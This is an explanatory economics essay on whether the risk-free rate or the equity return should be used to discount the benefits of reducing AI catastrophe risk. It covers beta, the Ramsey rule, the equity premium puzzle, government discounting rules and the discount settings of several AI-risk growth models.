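# Choosing a Market Discount Rate for Reducing AI Catastrophe Risk

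## Why the choice between a 1 percent and a 7 percent return matters

Economists use discounting to compare money at different dates. A benefit counts for less the later it arrives, and the discount rate sets how much less for each year of waiting. Governments discount when they evaluate a dam or a pollution rule, and companies do so when they evaluate a new factory. The same method applies to AI risk. Many researchers expect advanced AI to raise living standards, and many also fear that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Mitigation means spending or restraint today that lowers the chance or the harm of such a catastrophe. Because its cost comes now and its benefit comes later, whether a given amount of mitigation is worthwhile depends partly on the discount rate.

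Economists often take the discount rate from financial markets, where they find two very different candidates. Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, put the average return after inflation at about 1 percent a year on very short-term US government bills and about 7 percent on a broad index of US shares. The return on bills stands in for the risk-free rate, r_f, the return on an asset whose payoff is certain. The return on shares, or equity return, includes compensation for bearing risk. Weitzman was writing about climate change, but anyone who uses market returns to value AI mitigation has the same two rates to choose from.

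### What the rate does to distant benefits

The present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years is B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At 1 percent, the divisor over 50 years is about 1.64, so a benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years is worth about 61 today. At 7 percent, the divisor is about 29.5 and the same benefit is worth about 3. A project's net present value is its discounted benefits minus its discounted costs, and the project passes a cost-benefit test if the result is positive. If the project costs 20 today, its net present value is about 41 at 1 percent and about −17 at 7 percent, so it passes only at the lower rate.

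The choice of rate matters more the further away a benefit is. A benefit ten years away is worth less than twice as much today at 1 percent as at 7 percent, but one 50 years away is worth about 18 times as much. Weitzman calculates that at 150 years, with continuous compounding, the ratio is over 8,000. The rate matters for AI even though much of the worry concerns the next decade or two, because a society that averts a catastrophe in ten years keeps everything that would have followed, and most of that lies further out. A benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 100 today at 1 percent and only about 14 at 7 percent.

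The discount rate strongly affects estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in today's money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Weitzman lists estimates that use the same set of climate-economy models and differ only in the discount rate. In 2007 dollars, the cost is $266 a ton at 1 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent. A government that based its carbon tax on these estimates would set a heavy tax at 1 percent and almost none at 7 percent.

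### Taking the rate from markets or from ethics

Economists who follow the descriptive approach take the discount rate from actual returns. Gollier (2024) argues in *Discounting* that if a safe investment turns one dollar into four over 35 years, or about 4 percent a year, nobody should put that dollar into another safe project that returns less. Economists who follow the prescriptive approach derive the rate from ethical judgments about how much weight later and richer people should get. The best-known figures in this dispute are William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach and used about 5.5 percent in his climate assessment. Stern took the prescriptive approach and used about 1.4 percent in a review he led for the British government. Using Stern's rate in Nordhaus's model raises the near-term social cost of carbon about tenfold. Kelleher, in *Descriptive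 Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, distinguishes five approaches instead of the usual two and thinks three of them are to some degree compatible.

Weitzman's 1 percent and 7 percent are both market returns, so choosing between them is a separate question from the dispute between prescriptivists and descriptivists. The two are easy to confuse because, according to *Prescriptivism, risk aversion, and intertemporal substitution in climate economics*, prescriptivists often call for rates as low as 1 percent and descriptivists for 5 percent or more. An economist who sets aside ethical arguments and wants only to match what investors earn still has to decide which investors' returns to use.

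The main tool on the prescriptive side is the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who set out the idea in 1928:

r = δ + γμ

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing is discounted merely because it comes later, and μ is trend growth, the average yearly growth of consumption. Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and γ measures how fast it falls. The discount rate is δ plus γ times μ.

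Gollier illustrates γ with two people, John and Croesus, where Croesus consumes twice as much as John. He supposes that people who did not know which of the two they would be might accept taking one dollar from John only if Croesus gained at least four, which corresponds to γ = 2. Suppose John is alive today and Croesus lives 35 years from now, in an economy growing at 2 percent a year, so that consumption doubles in that time. One dollar given up today then has to produce four dollars in 35 years, which implies a discount rate of 4 percent. The Ramsey rule gives the same rate when δ is zero. Gollier thinks δ should be zero when the people affected are future generations, because he considers it morally unacceptable to give people less weight for being born later, though he has no objection to one person being impatient about their own life.

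Economists agree on the Ramsey rule to a surprising degree. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked twelve economists how to discount regulations that affect future generations, and Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2012), including Nordhaus, used the rule to organise the answer in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* The rule also shows a weakness in copying past returns, which come from economies that grew at about 2 percent a year. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the same γ of 2 would give a discount rate of 20 percent, far above either market number. The rule fits even past returns poorly, since safe assets have paid less than it implies. The premium on shares has also been larger than simple theory predicts, which economists call the equity premium puzzle.

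### Risk and beta

Falling marginal utility also explains why people dislike risk. Suppose a person who consumes 40,000 a year faces a coin toss that would add or remove 10,000. With γ = 2, the loss would reduce their wellbeing about 1.7 times as much as the gain would raise it, so they would pay to avoid the toss even though it is fair on average. Economists therefore call γ relative risk aversion, and a higher γ means a stronger dislike of both risk and inequality.

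An uncertain project does not always deserve a high discount rate. An umbrella stall earns more in wet weeks than in dry ones, but rain has little to do with whether the country is rich or poor that year. An investor who also owns small stakes in a few hundred other businesses can spread this risk until it almost disappears, and so needs no extra return for bearing it. Fire insurance loses buyers money on average, since premiums have to cover the insurer's costs as well as the claims. People buy it anyway because it pays just after a fire, when the household is poor and each dollar does the most good.

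House fires average out across a country, so fire insurance protects the household but does little for society as a whole. Systematic risk, such as the risk of a depression, moves with total consumption and so cannot be diversified away. A project's beta (β) measures its exposure to this risk as the percentage change in its benefit that goes with a 1 percent change in consumption. A project with a beta of 2 loses about 2 percent of its benefit when consumption is 1 percent lower, which is when people need the benefit most. A project with a negative beta gains at such times, so it does for society what fire insurance does for the household. The umbrella stall's beta is close to zero.

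The standard formula, which Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, take from asset pricing theory, turns beta into a discount rate:

r = r_f + βπ

The risk premium, π, is the extra yearly return investors get on an asset that moves one for one with the whole economy. The risk-adjusted rate, which is used to discount a project's expected benefits, is the risk-free rate of 1 percent plus the project's beta times π. Weitzman treats the 7 percent return on shares as the return on the whole economy, which makes π 6 percentage points. A project with a beta of 1 therefore gets a rate of 7 percent, a beta of 0.5 gives 4 percent and a beta of zero gives 1 percent. A beta of −0.5 gives −2 percent, and at a negative rate society should be willing to pay more than 100 today for an expected benefit of 100 later. The right rate for a project can therefore be between 1 and 7 percent or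 outside that range, depending on its beta.

Betas vary considerably between sectors. Gollier and two co-authors estimated a beta of 2.27 for rail transport and −0.32 for hospitals, using US data from 1997 to 2018. Gollier combines these with a risk-free rate of 2.4 percent and a premium of 1.8 points, both derived from growth forecasts rather than markets, and gets discount rates of about 6.5 percent for railways and 1.8 percent for hospitals over a 90-year horizon.

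Another of his examples shows how much the timing of a payoff can matter. He considers three projects that each pay an expected $1,000 in a hundred years. Consumption has a 90 percent chance of growing by 2.33 percent a year for the century, making people about ten times richer than today, and a 10 percent chance of shrinking by 1 percent a year, leaving them with a little over a third of what they have now. He sets γ at 2 and δ at zero.

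| Payoff if consumption grows | Payoff if consumption shrinks | Value today | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $747 | 0.29% |
| $500 | $5,500 | $4,068 | −1.40% |
| $1,100 | $100 | $83 | 2.49% |

Every row has the same average payoff, but the project that pays mostly in the bad century is worth almost fifty times as much as the one that pays mostly in the good century. Nearly all the value comes from the 10 percent chance of decline, because a dollar would then relieve poverty. Gollier picked the numbers for illustration, and a smaller chance of decline would shrink the gap. Still, most economists seem to accept the principle. In a survey of 948 professional economists reported by AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, three-quarters recognised the need to adjust discount rates for projects with different risk profiles.

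### Why AI risk is probably systematic

Economic models of AI growth and catastrophe weigh the extra consumption AI would bring if people survive against the chance that they do not. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses such a model to ask how long a society should keep running a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build the technology and weighs consumption given up today against a lower chance of extinction. Discounting can change the result of these comparisons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes the case in which extinction is eventually certain, and with a positive discount rate, the early gains from faster growth may still outweigh it.

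The danger from AI is probably related to the state of the economy, because the technology that could cause the disaster could also drive economic growth. If the two were unrelated, mitigation would resemble the umbrella stall, with a beta near zero and a discount rate near 1 percent. In the 2023 paper, Jones argues that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are also the ones that seem most likely to pose existential risk. This is a judgment he does not measure, but it is hard to see how a system could be powerful enough to endanger everyone and have no effect on the economy.

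The sign of beta depends on how catastrophe risk is linked to consumption. Stronger AI may raise both together, so that the benefits of mitigation come mostly in rich futures. This growth channel makes beta positive and pushes the rate up to the equity return or past it. But a survivable catastrophe, which destroys part of consumption and leaves people alive, would make them poor just when mitigation is worth most. This damage channel makes beta negative, and the right rate would then be below 1 percent. Climate economists have the same disagreement over the climate beta.

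An economist who wants a market-based discount rate for AI mitigation first needs to establish what the 1 and 7 percent returns each measure and how much of each is compensation for risk. The next step is to check where the rate enters the model. A market return applies to consumption, while many AI models discount wellbeing, and a 7 percent rate means something quite different in each case. Only then does the economist need to consider the sign of beta. A nonzero beta changes the expected benefits as well as the discount rate, so both need adjusting. Extinction needs separate treatment because beta measures how a benefit moves with consumption, and nobody is alive to consume after an extinction.

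## What the risk-free rate and the equity return each measure

The 1 percent and 7 percent returns are long-run US averages, and both depend on which data economists average. Dietz and colleagues use about 150 years of US data from the economist Robert Shiller and estimate a real risk-free rate of about 1.6 percent and a risk premium of about 4.8 percentage points, which together imply an equity return of about 6.4 percent.

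Other rich countries have similar records. *The Rate of Return on Everything* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) reports returns for 16 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015. After inflation, short-term bills averaged about 1 percent a year, long-term government bonds about 2.5 percent and shares just under 7 percent. Housing returned about as much as shares but varied much less from year to year.

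### Choices that move each number

The 1 percent figure comes from Treasury bills, which the US government repays within a year. Bills cannot guarantee a saver a given sum in 30 years, because the saver would have to keep reinvesting at unknown future rates. An inflation-linked bond held for its full 30 years guarantees the sum, and long bonds usually pay more than bills. In March the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, forecast this year's real Treasury rates at 1.1 percent on three-year debt, 1.6 percent on ten-year debt and 2.0 percent on 30-year debt (OMB 2026). These forecasts come from the federal budget's assumptions, not traded yields, but they give a fair idea of current rates, which may already reflect expectations about AI. At 2 percent, a benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years is worth about 37 today,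 compared with 61 at 1 percent.

The estimated risk-free rate also depends on which price index is used to adjust for inflation. OMB (2023) calculated an average real yield of 1.7 percent on ten-year government debt over 30 years by subtracting consumer price inflation. It then added 0.3 points, for a rate of 2.0 percent, because it preferred a broader index of consumer spending that rises more slowly.

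To measure the return on shares, economists first have to choose a kind of average. If shares gain 50 percent one year and lose 30 percent the next, the arithmetic mean is 10 percent, but an investor who started with 100 has only 105, a compound return of about 2.5 percent a year. The gap is wider when returns swing more. In the data for 16 countries, the arithmetic mean for shares is nearly 7 percent and the compound return is under 5 percent. The arithmetic mean is more suitable here because it estimates an expected return, and the risk-adjusted rate applies to a project's expected benefits.

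Borrowing also raises the return on shares. Suppose a company's factories earn 5 percent and lenders supplied half the money at 2 percent, so the shareholders earn 8 percent. If the factories' return drops by one point, the shareholders' return drops by two. Shares therefore carry more risk than the businesses behind them, and their premium is larger than π, the premium on the economy as a whole. *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* (Gollier 2026) uses an estimate of 2.2 points for the premium on a claim to all of GDP. With a risk-free rate of 1 percent, a project with a beta of 1 would have a discount rate of 3.2 percent instead of 7 percent. This correction lowers the upper candidate rate far more than the choice between bills and bonds raises the lower one.

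The 7 percent average return on an index of shares is easy to confuse with the 7 percent rate that OMB uses. The first is what investors receive after companies have paid corporate tax. The second is an estimate of the average pretax return on private capital, as Weitzman (2013) notes in *A Primer on Discounting Climate Risks*. The pretax return includes what the government collects, so it measures what an investment produces for society as a whole. The after-tax return is closer to what a saver gets for waiting.

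Weitzman uses US shares partly because the American market is large and has a long, uninterrupted record. But an average over markets that survived leaves out cases like Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, where shareholders lost nearly everything, so it probably overstates the return an investor could have expected at the start.

### Deriving both rates from consumption

Economists can also calculate what the two rates should be from people's preferences and the growth of consumption. Dietz and colleagues give the same formulas as Weitzman's *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). Both assume a representative person who discounts later wellbeing at the rate δ and whose marginal utility is c^(−γ) when consumption is c. Yearly consumption growth, x, is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

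Suppose this person gives up one unit of consumption today for a certain e^(r_f) units next year. At the market rate they are just indifferent, so the wellbeing they lose today equals the discounted wellbeing they expect to gain:

1 = e^(r_f − δ) × E[e^(−γx)]

E stands for the average over all possible growth rates, and e^(−γx) is marginal utility next year relative to today. When x follows a bell curve, the average of e^(−γx) is e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms gives the risk-free rate:

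r_f = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, and the third accounts for uncertainty, which lowers the rate. For example, with γ = 2, a person whose consumption is equally likely to double or halve would value an extra unit of consumption a quarter as much as today if consumption doubled and four times as much if it halved. On average, the extra unit is worth about 2.1 times as much as today, so the person wants to save more and will accept a lower return.

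The risk premium follows from the same steps applied to an asset with a beta of 1, which pays e^x next year. Its value today is e^(−δ) × E[e^((1−γ)x)], and its expected payoff is e^(μ + ½σ²). The rate that turns the expected payoff into today's value is r_f plus γσ², so

π = γσ²

The premium is larger when people dislike risk more and when the economy is more volatile.

### The equity premium puzzle

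Consumption in the United States grew about 2 percent a year over the past century, with a standard deviation of about 4 percent. With γ = 2, the formula gives a premium of 2 × 0.04², or 0.32 percentage points. The observed premium of 4.8 points is 15 times as large, a gap known as the equity premium puzzle. The model also gives a risk-free rate of about 3.7 percent with δ at zero, more than double the 1.6 percent that safe assets have paid.

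Assuming that people dislike risk more does not solve both problems. Dietz and colleagues also try γ = 10 to acknowledge the puzzle. This raises the premium to 1.6 points, a third of what it should be, but it also raises the risk-free rate to 12 percent. Weitzman assumed volatility of 2 percent and solved for the preferences that would produce a risk-free rate of 1 percent and a premium of 6 points. He got a γ of about 150 and a δ of about 151 percent a year. Nobody behaves as if γ were 150, which would mean that a person who consumes 1 percent more than their neighbour gets less than a quarter as much wellbeing from an extra dollar as the neighbour does.

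How much beta matters depends on how economists resolve the puzzle. Weitzman also set γ to 2 and δ, μ and σ to 2 percent each, which he thought many economists would find reasonable. The risk-free rate is then 5.9 percent and the equity return 6.0 percent, so every project with a beta between 0 and 1 gets a rate of about 6 percent. An economist who trusts the model more than the market data can therefore almost ignore beta. With historical market returns, the same projects get rates from 1 to 7 percent, so an economist who trusts the data has to estimate beta.

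Part of the puzzle may come from measurement. Using Gollier's premium of 2.2 points for a claim on GDP, instead of the premium on shares, removes more than half of the gap, but the model's 0.32 points is still only about a seventh of the 2.2 points.

Rare disasters could explain much of the rest. Investors may fear collapses that seldom or never appear in the data, and accept a low return on safe assets because those would keep their value in a collapse. Suppose consumption has a 2 percent chance each year of falling by 40 percent, and γ is 4. After such a fall, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 7.7 times as much as before. An asset that pays in proportion to consumption then earns a premium of about 4.8 points, even if consumption is steady in every other year. These round numbers make the risk-free rate too low, at about −5 percent with growth of 2 percent and no pure time preference,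 but they show how a small chance of disaster can matter more than decades of ordinary recessions. Following the economist Robert Barro, Gollier adds disasters of this kind to make his model match market returns.

If this explanation is right, the observed premium is a real price for bearing risk and a government should use it. Most of the premium would then be compensation for exposure to disasters, so a beta estimated from ordinary years could be badly misleading. The behavior of AI mitigation's benefits when consumption collapses would matter most, and no historical data on AI can show that.

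Weitzman offers a more radical explanation based on fat tails, meaning extreme outcomes that are more likely than a bell curve implies. The formulas above assume that people know μ and σ, but in practice they have to estimate both from a limited number of past years. To account for this uncertainty, they should replace the bell curve with a Student-t distribution, which has the same centre but thicker tails. The chance of a very large fall in consumption then shrinks slowly as the fall gets larger, while marginal utility grows exponentially, so expected marginal utility is infinite. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up almost anything today for one certain unit of consumption later.

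Few people would accept that conclusion, so an economist must set a limit on how bad the worst outcomes can be, and the answer then depends on that limit. Fat tails could account for both puzzles with ordinary values of γ and δ. They would also make the formula r_f + βπ unreliable for the catastrophes people worry about, since a single average premium cannot capture beliefs about events far outside the historical record. Economists still disagree about which explanation is right. Weitzman wrote in 2007 that thousands of articles had not produced an agreed answer.

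### Why neither rate fits by default

In his review of Stern's climate report, Weitzman was unconvinced by Stern's rate of 1.4 percent. But he also thought Stern's critics had not justified a rate of 6 or 7 percent, because their models took a beta of 1 for granted.

Most climate models at the time calculated damage as a percentage of output. In these models, doubling output doubles both the damage at a given temperature and the benefit of avoiding it. This gives a beta of 1 and points to the equity return. Weitzman argued that economists had adopted this assumption because it was simple, without thinking hard about whether it was true. Climate change mostly affects what he called outdoor activities, such as farming, coastlines and the natural world, while most future growth will probably come from technology used indoors. A century from now, damage to farms in Bangladesh may have little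 to do with progress in computing or medicine, which would put beta well below 1.

Weitzman set beta at 0.5 for illustration and got a rate of 1.7 percent for benefits a century away, while the formula r_f + βπ gives 4 percent for the same beta. The two rates differ because Weitzman used beta for the share of a project's expected payoff that behaves like the economy, and treated the rest as unrelated to it. If the expected payoff is 100 in a century, the half that behaves like the economy is worth about 0.05 today at the equity return of 7 percent, and the other half is worth about 18.4 at the risk-free rate of 1 percent. Nearly all the value is in the second half, so the rate for the whole project is close to the risk-free rate. At 4 percent, the payoff would be worth only about 1.8.

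In this version the rate also falls as payoffs get further away. For a beta of 0.5, Weitzman's later primer gives 4 percent for immediate payoffs, 2.3 percent at 50 years, 1.7 percent at 100 and 1.3 percent at 200. The standard formula keeps the rate constant because it assumes that a 1 percent change in consumption always changes the benefit by the same percentage. Choosing between the two versions for a project that lasts a century is largely guesswork.

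Home prices offer some evidence of how people value such distant payoffs. In Britain and Singapore, many people buy a home on a lease of 99 to 999 years, after which it returns to the landowner. Others buy the freehold and own the home forever. The difference in price between otherwise identical homes is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) found that homes with about 100 years left on the lease sold for at least 10 percent less than comparable freeholds, and concluded that buyers discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6 percent a year. If buyers discounted at 7 percent and expected rents to grow at 0.7 percent, the gap would be only about 0.2 percent.

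Leases of 700 years or more sell for about the same price as freeholds, so a dislike of leases probably doesn't explain the lower price of shorter ones. Housing is also a risky asset, so a low rate on distant rents is hard to reconcile with a constant risk premium of several percentage points. The study covers homes in two countries and cannot settle the rate for AI mitigation, but it is some of the best evidence that people in an actual market do not treat the distant future as nearly worthless.

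### The rates governments use

The US government has used 7 percent as an official discount rate since 1992, when OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised*, which covers federal programs, made it the standard rate for public investment. For regulations, OMB (2003) told agencies in Circular A-4 to use both 3 percent, the real return on long-term government debt, and 7 percent, the pretax return on private capital. OMB reasoned that some regulations reduce people's consumption and others displace private investment. According to Gollier, Nordhaus called this discussion "completely confused" because he thought most of the difference between the two rates was a risk premium on leveraged corporate capital. Gollier adds that the guidance left unclear which rate should decide a case, and that the first Trump administration was able to choose 7 percent for carbon.

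Officials first took account of beta in 2010, when a government working group estimated the social cost of carbon using discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. It included the 5 percent rate in case climate damage rises and falls with market returns.

OMB rewrote both circulars in 2023. The new A-4 dropped the 7 percent rate and used 2.0 percent for benefits already adjusted for risk. Analysts make this adjustment by replacing a benefit with the certain amount that people would accept instead, which is smaller, or larger if the benefit works as insurance. OMB (2023) used government debt to set the risk-free rate on the grounds that people can use such debt to move consumption from the present to the future without risk. For federal programs whose benefits had not been adjusted, the new A-94 set a rate of 3.1 percent. Gollier explains that OMB calculated this rate by adding 0.45 times a premium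 of 2.5 points to the risk-free rate. The premium is the equity premium with the effect of leverage removed, and 0.45 is the beta of the sectors most like government investment, which OMB in effect applied to every project.

The 2023 default rate also fell for effects further in the future, from 2.0 percent for effects up to 2079 to 1.1 percent for effects between 2164 and 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Uncertainty about future rates is one reason for such a schedule. Weitzman gives the example of an economist who thinks that 6 percent and 1.4 percent are equally likely to be right. Over a century, the average of the two present values corresponds to a rate of about 2 percent, because the present value at 6 percent is close to zero.

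The new rules applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 until OMB withdrew them in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump had ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought back the 1992 rules for federal programs. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency told staff that autumn to replace 2 percent with 3 and 7 percent in a tool for valuing cleaner air. A federal agency that proposed an AI safety regulation today would have to report the regulation's benefits at 3 and 7 percent, though the 2003 guidance also allows a lower rate as an extra test when a rule affects future generations. OMB's 2026 rates of 1.1 to 2.0 percent apply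 only to narrower questions, such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building.

Other governments handle risk differently. Gollier describes the following rules, all in real terms.

| Country | Official rate | How the rule treats risk |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.2% plus 2% times beta | Analysts estimate a beta for each project |
| Netherlands | 1.6%, 2.25% or 2.9% | Lowest for fixed costs, highest for benefits that depend strongly on the economy |
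| Norway | 4%, recommended in 2012 | One rate that includes an average premium of 1.5 points |
| United Kingdom | 3.5% | One rate, based on the Ramsey rule |
| United States (regulations) | 3% and 7% | Two rates, with no beta for the project |

France is the only country that requires a separate beta for every project. A project with a beta of 1 is discounted at 3.2 percent, and one with a beta of −0.5 at 0.2 percent. For more distant benefits, the government lowers the risk-free rate and raises the premium, so beta matters more.

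Gollier estimates the loss from using a single discount rate for all projects. In his model, if everyone discounts at the average cost of capital, the loss is equivalent to about 15 percent of the world's wealth. If everyone uses the risk-free rate, so many projects pass the cost-benefit test that governments can't fund them all, and the loss reaches 45 percent when they fund 60 percent of those that pass. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on his assumptions about disasters and about how much betas vary. His finding that a single rate causes losses is more convincing, because such a rate overvalues projects that pay off in good times relative to those that pay off in bad times.

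Norway gave up its beta-based system, which it had used since 1997 with rates from 3.5 to 8 percent. A government report argued that the freedom to judge a project's risk allowed interested parties to pick assumptions that favoured them. In France, Gollier says, lobbyists for high-beta industries have tried to bring back a single rate or to cut the premium, sometimes by citing the equity premium puzzle. The problem would probably be worse for AI mitigation, because there is no history from which to estimate its beta and many companies have a financial stake in it. For one-off public projects that no private company could sell, Weitzman suggests starting with a beta of 0.5 and arguing for any change from that.

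## How a market return enters an AI-risk model

A market return is the price of moving money between dates. Some analyses of AI risk add up money, while others add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and a rate of 7 percent a year is far harsher when applied to wellbeing. Economists can use a market return to discount expected money benefits, to discount benefits they have already adjusted for risk, or to work out how impatient people are.

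### Discounting money

Suppose mitigation pays off in 35 years, when consumption is equally likely to have doubled or to be the same as today. The benefit is worth 160 if consumption has doubled and 40 if it has not, so the average is 100. Because the benefit quadruples when consumption doubles, its beta is 2. If γ is 2 and δ is zero, an extra unit of consumption is worth a quarter as much in the rich future as today, and the same as today in the stagnant one. The benefit's value today is half of 160 × ¼ plus half of 40 × 1, which is 40.

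Discounting at the risk-adjusted rate, r_f + βπ, gives the same value in one step. An expected benefit of 100 in 35 years is worth 40 today at a rate of about 2.7 percent. A safe asset that pays 100 in both futures is worth 62.5 today, so the risk-free rate is about 1.4 percent. The other 1.3 percentage points are the risk premium, βπ, for a beta of 2.

An economist can also adjust the benefit for risk instead of the rate. The 2 percent rate in the 2023 US guidance for regulations relies on this method. The adjusted benefit, called the certainty equivalent, is the certain amount that people would accept in place of the risky one. Here it is 64, because 64 discounted at the risk-free rate of 1.4 percent is again worth 40 today.

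The two methods agree as long as they are not mixed. Discounting 64 at 2.7 percent adjusts for the same risk twice and gives about 26, while discounting 100 at 1.4 percent does not adjust for risk and gives 62.5.

The risk-adjusted rate needs only market data and an estimate of beta, but it assumes that one beta describes the benefit in every future. AI mitigation may fit that assumption badly, since it could be worth nothing in most futures and an enormous amount in a few. Certainty equivalents let an economist list the futures and value the benefit in each one. But the economist must then choose γ explicitly, and ordinary values of γ explain investors' behavior poorly, as the equity premium puzzle shows.

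### Inferring impatience from a market return

Economists who model AI catastrophe usually add up wellbeing instead of money. They convert each year's consumption into wellbeing, multiply by the chance that people are still alive, and discount the result at δ. The conversion already accounts for the lower value of an extra dollar to richer people. It also accounts for the dislike of risk, because the model averages wellbeing over good and bad futures. The economist only has to choose δ, and a market return cannot serve as δ directly because it also reflects growth. Rearranging the Ramsey rule removes the growth term:

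δ = r − γμ

With growth of 2 percent a year, the two market returns imply very different attitudes to the future.

| Market return | γ | Inferred δ | Weight on wellbeing 50 years from now (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2 | −3% | 4.6 |
| 7% | 1 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 7% | 2 | 3% | 0.23 |

Setting δ to 7 percent without the subtraction is a worse mistake. With γ = 2, the model would then discount consumption at 11 percent and give wellbeing 50 years from now a weight of only 0.03.

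The inferred δ is 6 percentage points higher with the return on shares than with the return on bills, and this difference is the risk premium. The premium reflects how much people fear bad times and has nothing to do with how much a person born in 2076 matters. Matching δ to the return on shares treats this compensation for risk as impatience, which the model then applies to every future life. With a δ of 3 percent, a person alive in a century counts for about 5 percent as much as a person alive today, even in a future with no economic risk.

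This mistake matters mainly because the standard model's equity premium is far too small, so no single δ can fit both the return on shares and the safe rate. If δ matches the return on shares, the model's safe rate is also close to 7 percent. The model will then greatly undervalue a project with a beta near zero, which should be discounted at the actual safe rate of about 1 percent. The error is even larger for mitigation that works as insurance.

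Matching δ to the return on bills causes other problems. A negative δ means that people count for more the later they live, which few people believe. It can also make total future wellbeing infinite, and a model cannot compare two infinite totals.

The Ramsey rule may give a negative δ because it ignores the effect of possible disasters on the safe rate. In the earlier example of rare disasters, the safe rate is about −5 percent when δ is zero, so matching a 1 percent return on bills requires a δ of about 6 percent. The same return is consistent with a δ of −3 percent or 6 percent, depending on how people think about disasters.

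The growth rate in the formula must also be the one investors expected. Two percent is a reasonable figure for the century that produced the average returns of 1 and 7 percent. If investors today expected AI to raise growth to 10 percent, a 1 percent bond yield with γ = 2 would imply a δ of −19 percent, but they probably don't expect growth that fast. An economist who wants to model fast growth should estimate δ from past returns and past growth, and keep it fixed when growth changes. The discount rate on consumption then rises with growth.

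### The rates in four models

Jones built two models of extinction risk, one for the decision to use AI and one for spending on mitigation. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, covers both questions and was revised in April 2026, making it the most recent of the four models. *GATE* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, models how AI automation affects growth. All four discount future wellbeing. The last column below gives the market return that each default discount rate implies under the Ramsey rule, assuming 2 percent growth.

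| Model | Default δ | γ | Implied market return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, decision to use AI | 1% | 2 (also 1 and 3) | 5% |
| Jones, spending on mitigation | 1% | 2 | 5% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 3% | 1.5 (also 0.7, 1 and 2) | 6% |
| GATE | 5% | 1.45 | 7.9% |

Every implied return is closer to the return on shares than to the return on bills, although none of these four defaults comes from a market return or uses beta. Readers can easily think beta is involved, because Jones's spending paper uses the letter β for a discount factor and GATE uses it for the discount rate.

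### Jones on whether to use AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. In the simplest version of the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount forever. If people use AI for T years, expected wellbeing is

e^(−0.01T) × (N/δ) × u(c₀e^(0.1T))

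Here N is the number of people, c₀ is consumption today and u converts consumption into wellbeing. δ only scales the whole expression, so the best T is the same at any discount rate.

It is best to stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly danger. Jones puts the value today at six times. With γ = 1, it reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the accumulated chance is 4 percent. If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is five, which is below today's value of six, so people should never start. The answer therefore depends heavily on γ and the yearly danger, but not on whether the market return is 1 percent or 7 percent.

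This result depends on treating all of history as a single moment. In a fuller version, consumption grows over time and AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Jones calculates the highest risk that people should accept. The discount rate now matters. It equals the rate of time preference minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Jones sets time preference minus births at 1 percent, without giving a reason, and mortality at 1 percent. He also tries −0.45 percent to show the effect of caring more about the future.

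The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction when γ is 2 and AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The bottom row applies his formula to the 3 percent that the return on shares implies.

| Time preference minus births | AI raises consumption only | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3% | 9.5% | 21% |

If AI only raises consumption, a lower discount rate makes people more cautious, because extinction destroys a future that counts for more. Even infinite consumption cannot compensate them, since with γ = 2 consumption can provide only limited wellbeing.

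The effect reverses if AI also halves mortality. Births stay the same in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster. At −0.45 percent, the total discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, which makes the future with AI about 11 times as valuable. Almost any gamble then looks worthwhile. Jones gets a milder result without faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles their lifespans, and nobody discounts the future, a 50 percent chance of extinction is worth accepting.

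The rate inferred from bills cannot be used in this model. With γ = 2 it is −3 percent, and adding 1 percent for mortality gives a total of −2 percent, which makes future wellbeing infinite with or without AI.

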